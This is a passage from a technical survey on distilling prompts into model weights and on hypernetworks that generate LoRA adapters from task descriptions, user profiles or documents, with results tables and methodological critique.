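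### Letting the student write the answers

In all these methods, the student trains on text it did not generate, but in use it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, the student may start an answer with "Well, it depends". The teacher's well-formatted answers never start that way, so the student has not been trained to return to the rule from there.

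Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answer without the text. The teacher then reads the text, the query and the student's answer, and its probabilities at each position become the target. Training is on-policy if the answers come from the model in training and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also swap the two distributions:

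L = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

This objective uses reverse KL, while the earlier one used forward KL. Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for leaving out words the teacher would use. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for using words the teacher would avoid.

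The difference matters when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher is almost evenly split between "Yes" and "Sure" and hardly ever says "Well", and the student has to settle for one of two approximations:

| | "Yes" | "Well" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Student that spreads its probability evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
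| Student that mostly says "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL favours the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though it breaks the rule by starting with "Well" a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the student that mostly outputs "Yes", which loses variety but rarely produces anything the teacher would avoid. When the rule is strict, losing variety is usually better than breaking the rule.

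Ye and colleagues distilled lists of lessons and system prompts. A model had drawn the lessons from its own attempts at mathematics problems or at two simple grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. The system prompts, which are standing instructions from the operator, were for answering medical questions or recognising hateful posts. The off-policy baseline used forward KL on the teacher's answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or the share of games won. The first three rows show results for the best of the candidate lists of lessons.

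| Task and model | No text | Text in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
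| Hateful posts, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Hateful posts, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Hateful posts, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training did better in eight of nine cases, though some margins are small. In Sokoban, it led by three wins in 128 games. For mathematics and the games, Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained models' scores. Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt in every case, but the students were also trained on problems that the prompted model wasn't given, so their higher scores aren't evidence that an instruction works better in the weights than in a prompt.

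Keeping the teacher frozen was important. When the teacher changed along with the student, the result fell from 53.9% to 18.8% in Sokoban and from 56.8% to 50.0% in a medical test. Bhargava and colleagues had gained from letting the teacher change, so the approach can work, but it is evidently fragile.

Ye and colleagues changed both who wrote the answers and the direction of the KL, so their comparison doesn't show which change helped. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL throughout and varied only the writer. On chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.0% with answers written by the student and 65.3% with answers written by the teacher, so the choice of writer matters even without reverse KL.

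They also found that on-policy training needed about five times as many tokens as off-policy training to reach 78% accuracy on questions about recent events, although off-policy training then levelled off at a lower accuracy. The student generates its answers without the text, so they soon drift into generalities. Given such an answer, the teacher mostly predicts the same continuation as the student, which leaves little to correct. In the chemistry task, the average divergence between teacher and student was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of the student's answers as in the last quarter.

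Their remedy lets the student write by default, but the teacher supplies the next token wherever the two models' distributions differ by more than a set threshold. This brought chemistry accuracy to 73.5%. On three tasks, it scored within 1.4 points of on-policy training or slightly above it, using 38–69% fewer training tokens.

### When the text returns

After training, the instruction may still appear in the prompt, for example if a user pastes the formatting rule again or an operator leaves the old system prompt in place. One would expect this to be harmless, since the model has already learned the instruction.

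In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation in 14 configurations: four models on medical questions and hateful posts, two pairings of teacher and student on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and two models on mathematics. In eight of the 14, showing the model the distilled text again lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without the text but only 65.3% with it. Of the questions it answered correctly without the text, it got 15.7% wrong with it, a share that Wang and colleagues call harm.

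This happens because the objective compares the teacher's output only with what the student produces without the text. Nothing in training controls the student's output when the text is present, so it can drift as the weights change.

The proposed remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β KL( q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | c, x, y_<t) )

Both distributions now come from the student, the first without the text and the second with it. The algorithm treats the first as a constant, so this term changes only how the model behaves with the text. The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments, and the term adds one forward pass per training step. Wang and colleagues also tried training the student to match the teacher both with and without the text. In their test on medical questions, accuracy with the text fell to about 66% early in training before it recovered.

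Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, harm fell to 1.6%, and accuracy with the text rose to 75.3%. Three of the game configurations, where harm fell by 14 to 33 points, account for much of the average reduction. In half of the 14 configurations, harm fell by less than four points or rose.

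The two exceptions were Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where harm rose from 7.1% to 7.5%, and Frozen Lake with a larger teacher and a smaller student, where it rose from 5.6% to 13.3%. In both cases, the text still helped after ordinary distillation, so the student had not fully absorbed it. Anchoring pulled the better output, produced with the text, towards the worse output produced without it. In Frozen Lake, the win rate with the text dropped from 86.5% to 70.1%.

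Wang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They played each game once with the text and once without, with moves chosen partly at random. A model can win a game on one attempt and lose it on the next, so some of the harm in the games is probably chance. The medical and hateful-post tests had no such randomness, but harm on them still ranged from 3.7% to 15.7%.

These results seem to contradict *Prompt Baking*, where adding the prompt again after training often helped. But *Prompt Baking* trained adapters on the teacher's answers with forward KL, whereas Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on the student's answers with reverse KL. The models and tasks also differed. Neither paper isolates the cause, so an engineer cannot assume either outcome for a new instruction.

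### Checking that the model has absorbed the text

The engineer should first test the trained model without the text, on queries not used for training or for deciding when to stop. That score is hard to interpret alone, so the engineer should also score the base model on the same queries with and without the text, then calculate what share of the gap between those two scores training has closed. For the formatting rule, some test queries should ask for instructions in wording that the training queries didn't use, and others should cover new subjects.

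Next, the engineer should run the same queries through the trained model with the text back in the prompt and compare each answer with the one given without the text, because gains and losses can cancel out in overall accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B scored 61.7% on mathematics without the text and 61.6% with it, but its harm was 15.9%. If the model samples its answers, the engineer also needs to run each query twice without the text to see how many answers change by chance.

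Unrelated queries show what else the training has changed. Some should be close to the boundary of the rule, such as a request for an opinion that should not be answered with a list. Others should test general abilities, with a separate score for each. In the chemistry experiment of Talaei and colleagues, on-policy training lowered the average over six general benchmarks by 4.5 points, off-policy training by 6.6, and their mixed method by 1.4. Most of the damage was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval score fell from 72.9 to 49.5 with on-policy training and to 66.8 with the mixed method. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, showed little forgetting with any of the methods. When Snell and colleagues taught a model addition, they avoided a similar loss by mixing 10,000 distillation examples with about 65,000 examples of other tasks.

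## Generating an adapter from a task description

Context distillation requires a new training run for every instruction. Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) is instead meta-trained once on hundreds of tasks and can then generate an adapter from a sentence or two describing a new task.

### From a sentence to two matrices

One of the paper's sample descriptions reads "Given the name of a country, your job is to provide its capital city." The base model is Mistral 7B, with a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers. The largest version of the hypernetwork goes through these steps:

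1. A ready-made embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns the description into 1,024 numbers.
2. A linear layer compresses them to 64 numbers.
3. The hypernetwork appends two learned vectors of 32 numbers each. One stands for the layer and comes from a table of 32 entries. The other stands for the type of matrix, query or value. The result has 64 + 32 + 32 = 128 numbers.
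4. A multilayer perceptron processes this vector. Three blocks in a row widen it to 512 numbers and narrow it to 128 again, and a last block leaves it at 512.
5. A final linear layer, the output head, turns the 512 numbers into 65,536 for a query matrix. Half of them fill A, which has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the other half fill B, which has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. For a value matrix, the head outputs 40,960 numbers, because B has only 1,024 rows.

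The software runs all 64 combinations of layer and matrix type as one batch to produce the adapter's 3,407,872 numbers. Every layer shares the same two heads, which together have 512 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 54.5 million weights. This is nearly all of the hypernetwork's weights, but a single output layer for the whole adapter would need 1.7 billion, 32 times as many.

Charakorn and colleagues also built two smaller versions that output less of the adapter at a time. These versions use additional learned vectors to mark whether the current piece belongs to A or B and, in the smallest version, which of the eight ranks it belongs to.

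| Version | Output for each item in the batch | Items per adapter | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A and B for one matrix | 64 | 55.3 million |
| M | Either A or B | 128 | 34.3 million |
| S | One row of A or one column of B | 1,024 | 4.9 million |

The smallest version is not much bigger than one of the adapters it generates.

In all three versions, the description affects the adapter only through the 64 numbers of step 2. These are probably enough to tell several hundred tasks apart, but may be too few for a long instruction with many separate conditions. The hypernetwork also generates the pieces for different layers independently. *LatentSkill* (2026), which generates adapters for agents, notes that Text-to-LoRA does not explicitly model interactions among layers, and *SHINE* raises much the same objection.

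In the L version, the weights of the output head start at zero, and its biases produce a random A and a B of zeros, as in ordinary LoRA. At the start of training, every description therefore yields the same adapter, which has no effect. Without this kind of initialisation, training was unstable and often failed.

### Copying adapters or training on tasks

Charakorn and colleagues compared two ways of training the hypernetwork. In one, which relies on copying, they trained an ordinary adapter on each task, then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce those adapters from the task descriptions. The loss was the absolute difference between the generated and trained weights.

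End-to-end training needs no existing adapters. As in *HyperTuning*, the hypernetwork learns directly from the errors that the base model makes with each generated adapter. The training targets are the dataset's reference answers, whereas context distillation uses the prompted model's output. The base model can therefore do better with a generated adapter than with the task description in its prompt.

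A hypernetwork can copy adapters well for a few known tasks. One trained on nine adapters matched their average score of 73.3. As the number of adapters used for training rose towards 479, performance on the training tasks fell to about 65% of the original adapters' performance.

On ten benchmarks absent from training, copying averaged 61.8 across the three hypernetwork sizes and end-to-end training averaged 66.3, with roughly ten hours of training for each. The base model scored 60.6 with the description in its prompt, so copying gained very little.

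The likely reason is that adapters for similar tasks do not have similar weights. Charakorn and colleagues compared the adapters for three benchmarks with the 479 adapters for the training tasks. The similarity of two task descriptions was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the adapters' A and B matrices (correlations between −0.01 and 0.01). But adapters did tend to perform better on a benchmark when their task descriptions were more similar to the benchmark's, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.27.

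Part of this follows from the way LoRA writes a weight change. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so endless pairs of matrices produce the same adapter. The simplest case flips every sign: −B and −A have the same product as B and A, although as lists of numbers they point in opposite directions. Suppose that two nearly identical tasks had ended up with these two versions. A hypernetwork that cannot separate the descriptions has to compromise between them, and halfway between A and −A is zero, which does nothing. End-to-end training avoids the problem because it scores only what the adapted model outputs, and either version would do.

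This seems to be only part of the explanation. Comparing the products BA raised the correlations to between 0.17 and 0.38, but a hypernetwork trained to reproduce the products did no better on new tasks than one trained to reproduce A and B. Separate training runs can also arrive at different products that work equally well, and no loss on the weights can remove that difference. An activation vector isn't split into factors, which may be one reason Sun and colleagues had more success with copying in their small test for *HyperSteer*.

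Other work suggests that copying trained adapters can sometimes work. *Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation* (2024) generated adapters from descriptions of six language-understanding tasks and matched or beat the trained originals. However, all six tasks were in the training data, and the comparison used the five best sets of weights sampled for each. *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained its generator on pairs of prompts and trained adapters, and used a handful of unlabelled prompts from the new task instead of a description. It reports average gains of up to 30% on unseen tasks over the strongest of the training adapters. Those adapters were made for other tasks, so they are an easier baseline than one adapter trained on all the tasks together.

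### The test on unseen tasks

For the main experiment, Charakorn and colleagues used 479 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection whose tasks range from sentiment classification to sorting lists. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 descriptions of each task, and they removed ten datasets that overlapped with the test benchmarks.

The ten benchmarks cover science questions, reading comprehension, common sense, school mathematics and programming. For each one, the hypernetwork generated three adapters from three new descriptions, and the reported score is the average across the three. Although the benchmarks were unseen in training, most are multiple-choice tests, like many of the training tasks. The training collection contains no programming tasks.

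| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 74.4 |
| Description in the prompt | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| One shared adapter for all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA, version L | 67.7 | 76.9 |

On Mistral 7B, Text-to-LoRA's generated adapter gains 11.9 points over the base model, but the shared adapter, which had no description, gains 10.5, so the description contributes at most 1.4 points. The generated adapter's 7.1-point lead over putting the description in the prompt is therefore weaker evidence for moving descriptions into the weights than it appears. On Llama 3.1 8B, the generated and shared adapters differ by 0.4 points, and the generated adapter leads prompting with the description by only 1.0. On Gemma 2 2B, where every method also had worked examples in the prompt, the generated adapters led the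 shared one by 1.2.

Most of the gain therefore comes from training on hundreds of tasks. Some of it probably comes from practice in answering in the required format. Each question in Winogrande, one of the common-sense tests, has two options, and the model is prompted to answer 1 or 2 without explanation. Guessing would score 50%, but the base model scored 45.0%, while the shared adapter scored 62.4%.

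More than half of the 1.4-point advantage comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the generated adapters scored 75.5 and the shared adapter scored 68.0. On school mathematics, the generated adapters scored lower than the shared adapter, 45.8 against 47.5.

Even 1.4 may overstate the hypernetwork's advantage over the shared adapter. Charakorn and colleagues report the best run for each size of hypernetwork, chosen from runs with different numbers of training tasks. The M version scored 67.5, but the S version scored 65.9, below the shared adapter. The L version also has 16 times as many trainable parameters as the shared adapter, which alone could improve its score. They did not test the shared adapter with the description in its prompt, which is the most natural alternative for someone who has both.

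In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) retrained Text-to-LoRA and the shared adapter on the same tasks. At rank 8, Text-to-LoRA scored 66.7 and the shared adapter 65.4. This 1.3-point gap was similar in size to the earlier one but was not statistically significant. With only ten benchmarks, the test could have missed a small real advantage. Both methods did worse at higher ranks, scoring 64.3 and 62.8 at rank 32.

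### The gap to task-specific adapters

An adapter trained on a benchmark's own training data should set the upper limit for one generated from a description. On the eight benchmarks in that comparison, Text-to-LoRA averaged 73.9 and the task-specific adapters averaged 75.8. Taken at face value, the 1.9-point gap means that a two-sentence description can nearly replace a labelled dataset.

The averages are close because two of the task-specific adapters were bad. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, the task-specific adapter overfitted its training data and scored 69.9, less than the unmodified base model, while the generated adapters scored 82.1. On Winogrande, the task-specific adapter scored 51.1 and the generated ones 64.2. The task-specific adapters did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, where they led by 92.6 to 66.5, and on OpenBookQA, where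 they led by 85.0 to 75.5. If they had equalled the generated adapters on PIQA and Winogrande, they would have been ahead by about 5 points overall.

In the rerun by Abdalla and colleagues, the task-specific adapter for PIQA scored 86.1. On the same eight benchmarks, the task-specific adapters averaged 75.9 and Text-to-LoRA averaged 72.0. Training an adapter on a labelled dataset still works considerably better than generating one from a description, provided that someone checks the trained adapter for overfitting.

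Charakorn and colleagues have evidence that the description affects the output. They recorded activations inside the hypernetwork for three new descriptions of each benchmark and plotted them in two dimensions. Activations for the same benchmark formed clusters, both at the compressed description and just before the output head, and those for the two programming benchmarks lay close together. The hypernetwork therefore generates different adapters for different tasks. The plots don't measure whether those differences improve the answers, and the scores suggest only a slight improvement on most of these benchmarks.

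### Adding training tasks

More training tasks should help a hypernetwork generalise. The table gives average scores on the ten benchmarks when the number of training steps grows from 160,000 to a million as tasks are added, and when it stays roughly constant.

| Training tasks | L, more steps | L, constant | M, more steps | M, constant | S, more steps | S, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
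| 64 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| 128 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| 256 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| 479 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

With more training steps, going from 64 to 479 tasks added 1.7 points for the L version and 2.3 for M. The S version peaked at 256 tasks, perhaps because it is too small to use more. These gains are modest for more than seven times as many tasks, and they are noisy. With 128 tasks, the L version scored 1.2 points lower after extra training, a difference almost as large as its whole advantage over the shared adapter. Varying the number of descriptions per task had no consistent effect.

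### Generating less of the adapter

If descriptions contribute so little on these benchmarks, a hypernetwork may not need to generate whole matrices. Abdalla and colleagues train one A and one B for each target matrix and share them across all tasks. For a new description, the hypernetwork outputs only a list z of eight numbers per matrix, and the weight change is

ΔW = B diag(z) A

where diag(z) is a matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an input x, the product Ax is a list of eight numbers, and each number in z scales one of them before the multiplication by B. The description can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse each of the eight shared directions, but it cannot add new ones. An adapter for Mistral 7B then depends on 8 × 64 = 512 numbers instead of 3.4 million. The system has 4.2 million trainable parameters and averaged 65.9 on the ten benchmarks, 0.8 points less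 than their rank-8 run of Text-to-LoRA with 55 million.

They also tried descriptions of cultures, such as a sentence on how people in Argentina use humour. The training data came from question-and-answer forums on Reddit for 14 countries, and the test was CulturalBench, a set of questions about everyday customs. Its easy form is multiple choice. The hard form turns each question into four true-or-false statements, and the model has to get all four right. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for countries that were absent from training:

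| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Mistral 7B) | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One shared adapter | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 63.6 | 32.1 |
| *Zhyper* | 67.8 | 36.3 |

Here the adapters generated by *Zhyper* beat the shared one by 2.9 points on the easy form and 7.2 on the hard one. Text-to-LoRA scored below the shared adapter on the easy form, so the design of the generator mattered as much as the presence of a description. For countries in the training data, a version of *Zhyper* that received only a country label instead of the text did as well as the full system, scoring 70.3 on the easy form against the full system's 70.2. The text helped only by letting the system handle countries outside the training data.

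### Profiles of individual users

Descriptions of users should matter more than descriptions of tasks. A task description applies to everyone who does the task, so a shared adapter can learn much of what the description contains. But two people who ask for a product review want different reviews, and no single adapter can suit both.

In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate adapters for individual users with a design close to Text-to-LoRA. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a summary of a user's past behaviour. The system adds a few relevant items from the user's history, embeds the text, and generates a rank-8 adapter. The tests include choosing tags for films and writing headlines in the user's style. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the generated text and what the user wrote. "Unusual" users are those whose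 profiles differ most from the ones in training.

| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, unusual users | ROUGE-L, random users | ROUGE-L, unusual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.505 | 0.532 | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| User summary in the prompt | 0.565 | 0.562 | 0.214 | 0.234 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| One shared adapter | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
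| Adapter trained on each user | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Adapter generated from the profile | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.244 | 0.243 |

The generated adapters beat the shared adapter by 5.8 points of accuracy on random users, four times the difference in the Text-to-LoRA experiment. They beat putting the user's full history in the prompt by only about half a point. On writing tasks, their large lead for random users comes mostly from one task, paraphrasing tweets. Without that task, their average ROUGE-L is 0.205, the same as for adapters trained on each user.

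The system picks history items to suit the current request, so the profile and the adapter change from one request to the next. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to store an adapter and reuse it. With the summary alone, which stays the same, accuracy on unusual users was 0.562, which is better than the shared adapter but no better than putting the summary in the prompt. The evidence that the right profile matters is mixed, because shuffled profiles cut accuracy to 0.535 while random ones cut it only to 0.570.

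The variety of training users mattered more than their number. When Tan and colleagues drew training users from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10, the classification F1 score for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Increasing the share of users included in training from 20% to 100% made almost no difference.

In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) generate adapters for models small enough to run on phones, using a set of the user's own texts instead of a description. They compare these adapters with a shared adapter trained to use the user's examples in the prompt, a comparison that is missing for Text-to-LoRA. On reviews, Reddit posts and titles of research papers, the generated adapters had the best or nearly the best average word overlap with what users had actually written in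 every configuration. On reviews and posts, they improved the score of more than three quarters of users in almost every case. However, the shared adapter with examples in the prompt assigned higher probabilities to the users' actual text, so the ranking depends on the measure.

Augenstein and colleagues used context distillation in training the hypernetwork, with the prompted model as the teacher, and found this highly beneficial. They also warn that the hypernetwork would work poorly for someone who writes unlike anybody in the training data, and that only training on that person's own data is likely to help much.

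A generated adapter can be the starting point for such training. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) generates an adapter from a task description with Text-to-LoRA, then inserts a small matrix C between the adapter's matrices B and A to get BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, so the adapter is unchanged at first. The method then freezes A and trains B and C in a single pass over ten of the user's past examples. With Qwen3-0.6B as the base model, it averaged 0.378 over six personalisation tasks. Conventional training of a separate adapter for each user averaged 0.355, even though it also used 50 examples of each task from other users. The advantage came from the classification and rating tasks. On the writing tasks, the conventional adapters were equal or slightly better.

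Researchers have since extended the approach to other areas. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) conditions a hypernetwork on an instruction to adapt a model that processes sound, and *vSFT* cites versions of the approach for code repositories and agent skills.

### Writing a description

The hypernetwork was trained only on descriptions of a certain style, so a new description should resemble them. For Text-to-LoRA, GPT-4o mini wrote the training descriptions from sample questions and answers. It was instructed to write short, simple and varied descriptions of what the task is about and which skills and knowledge it requires. The descriptions could include reasoning steps but could not mention the answer format.

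When Charakorn and colleagues trained on the definitions that came with the datasets instead, the average score fell from 67.7 to 66.5. The suggested explanation is that the definitions, written by many different people, were inconsistent in template and level of detail. A mismatch in style between the training and test descriptions could also have contributed. The experiment changed the training data, so it is only indirect evidence about how to phrase a single request.

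For a tool that sorts customers' emails, a description in the right style would be "Read a customer's email and decide which department should deal with it. This requires recognising the main problem and knowing what each department does." The instruction "Reply with one word: billing, shipping or returns" belongs in the prompt, because it consists almost entirely of information that the training descriptions left out. In the benchmark tests, the instructions about answer format were also in the prompt.

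Vague descriptions are risky. In one of the paper's examples, an adapter generated from "solve this task please" did not correct the base model's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about sheep, while adapters generated from two fuller descriptions did. A description of the wrong task can do more damage than a vague one. Charakorn and colleagues suggest having a language model adjust the user's wording to fit the task. It is also worth generating adapters from three or four versions of a description and comparing them on a few real examples, using the base model with the description in its prompt as the baseline.

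The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. Replacing the default with activations from Mistral 7B changed the average score by 0.3 points.

The rule from the earlier example, one sentence followed by a numbered list, concerns only format. Text-to-LoRA's training doesn't link such descriptions to the behaviour they describe, so a user has no reason to expect the generated adapter to follow the rule. A hypernetwork for formatting rules would need meta-training on many different formatting instructions, each paired with answers that follow it. For a single rule, it is safer to put the rule in the prompt or make an adapter by context distillation.

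## Generating an adapter from a document

Text-to-LoRA compresses a description into 64 numbers, which cannot hold the contents of a product manual. Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, takes every token of a document as input. It generates an adapter that should let the base model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

### From activations to A and B

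The base model in the main experiments is Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers. The adapter has rank 8 and changes one matrix per layer, the last one in the feed-forward network, which has 9,216 inputs and 2,304 outputs. For a 300-token page of a manual, the steps are:

1. The frozen base model reads the page, and the software keeps the activations. At each layer these are 300 vectors of 2,304 numbers.
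2. A small network reduces each vector to 512 numbers.
3. Cross-attention turns the 300 vectors of each layer into eight. In the base model's own attention, every token produces a query. Here the queries come from a fixed set of learned vectors, so the number of results does not depend on the length of the page.
4. An output head for that layer turns each of the eight vectors into 11,520 numbers. The first 9,216 form one row of A, and the other 2,304 form one column of B.

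Each of the eight vectors therefore supplies one of the adapter's eight ranks, and the whole adapter has 8 × 11,520 × 26 ≈ 2.4 million numbers.

Because the base model processes the document, the hypernetwork does not have to learn language from scratch. But every new base model needs a newly trained hypernetwork.

The hypernetwork takes activations as input, and these need not come from text. In one experiment, Charakorn and colleagues used a vision-language model to produce the activations and trained the hypernetwork on text alone. They then fed photographs to the vision-language model and generated adapters for Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model. With these adapters, Gemma picked the correct class out of ten 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

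### Distilling many documents at once

Ordinary context distillation looks for the one adapter that minimises the divergence between teacher and student for one text. Doc-to-LoRA minimises the same divergence averaged over many texts, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters φ instead of an adapter:

L(φ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( p(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y_<t; H_φ(c)) ) ]

As before, p is the teacher and q is the student, which now uses the generated adapter H_φ(c). The average E runs over documents as well as questions and answers.

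The hypernetwork uses the same parameters φ to generate every document's adapter, so what it learns from one text carries over to the next. A new document needs only a forward pass because the optimization was done during meta-training. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes this as doing the compute-heavy training once so that each later update takes little compute.

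Meta-training can also make up for a shortage of questions about any one document. On the 100 SQuAD passages mentioned earlier, ordinary distillation with 100 questions per passage reached a relative score of 0.650 and took more than ten minutes. Doc-to-LoRA reached 0.866 in a fraction of a second. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the hypernetwork has learned to imitate distillation over a much larger set of questions, because it was trained on millions of documents, though with only about ten questions for each. They also offer a less favorable explanation, that it has learned to treat every later question as being about the document.

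The choice of objective contributed to this. The earlier scores for the two objectives, 0.819 and 0.763, come from hypernetworks halfway through training. The difference could have narrowed with more training, though the fully trained hypernetwork scores about the same on SQuAD as the half-trained one.

### Joining the adapters of several chunks

Eight ranks per layer may be too few for a long manual. Doc-to-LoRA therefore splits a long document into chunks, generates a rank-8 adapter for each, and joins them along the rank dimension. For two chunks, it stacks A₁ on top of A₂ and puts B₁ and B₂ side by side. The result has rank 16, and its product is

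BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The two sides are equal because a matrix product sums the contributions of each rank. Ranks 1 to 8 come from the first chunk and ranks 9 to 16 from the second.

Suppose that two chunks each produce a rank-1 adapter. The first gives A₁ = (1, 0) and B₁ = (0, 1), and the second gives A₂ = (1, 1) and B₂ = (2, 0), with both B's written as columns. The joined A has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the joined B has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and their product BA has rows (2, 2) and (1, 0). This equals the sum of B₁A₁, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and B₂A₂, which has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). For the input (1, 0), the first chunk contributes (0, 1), the second contributes (2, 0), and the joined adapter gives their sum, (2, 1).

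The adapter can grow with the document, and the same arithmetic would let an engineer add up the adapters of separate documents. But both updates apply to every input, so the second chunk's update also applies to a question about the first. The sum is also the same in any order, so if the base model reads each chunk separately, the joined adapter doesn't record which came first. If the second chunk begins "Then press it again", the model reads it without the earlier text that identifies the button.

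### The training data

Most of the training texts come from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The rest are passages from question-answering datasets, including the training splits of SQuAD, DROP and ROPES, three datasets also used for testing. The texts average 277 tokens, and the longest has 2,344.

Charakorn and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the size of this collection. In the more detailed one, they report about 3.2 million texts, with ten questions for each web page. In their ICML slides, they report 20 million texts with five question–answer pairs each. The detailed description also includes a count of 101 million combinations of text, question and answer, which fits 20 million times five but not 3.2 million times ten. But its figure of about 900 million tokens for the web collection fits 3.2 million texts of average length. The total of about 100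 million training examples is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of different texts remains uncertain.

Training has two stages because it tended to become unstable when the hypernetwork had to generate several adapters per text from the start. For the first 80,000 steps, each text is kept whole. For the remaining 20,000, half of the texts are kept whole, 12% are split into two chunks, and the rest are split into three to eight. The second stage trains the hypernetwork to produce adapters that still work when added together.

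Removing the question-answering datasets raised the relative score slightly on SQuAD and ROPES but lowered it from 0.655 to 0.574 on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic.

### How much of the document comes through

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can retrieve one fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. For this test, Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, split into at most eight chunks, and tested it with chunks of 1,024 tokens. Retrieval was nearly perfect for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, which Sakana AI says is five times the base model's context window. At that length, the adapter combines 40 chunks and has rank 320.

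This is an impressive extrapolation, but the task is narrow. Training and testing used the same question, so the hypernetwork could learn to extract one kind of fact and discard everything else. The hypernetwork was also a simplified version of Doc-to-LoRA, trained on the correct answers rather than the teacher's probabilities.

Real questions about a document can be about anything in it. The table gives Doc-to-LoRA's ROUGE-L scores as a share of the base model's score with the document in its prompt. SQuAD, ROPES and DROP have short passages, while the other three tests include documents of up to 32,000 tokens, which the base model can read only in part. The last column shows ordinary distillation with 20 generated questions per passage in the first three tests and 25 per document in the others.

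| Test | Base model with the document | Doc-to-LoRA, relative | Ordinary distillation, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.689 |
| ROPES | 0.746 | 0.906 | 0.776 |
| DROP | 0.454 | 0.655 | 0.504 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.339 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| QASPER | 0.384 | 0.534 | 0.480 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.394 | 0.481 | 0.528 |

(The ablation experiments put the SQuAD figure at 0.814.)

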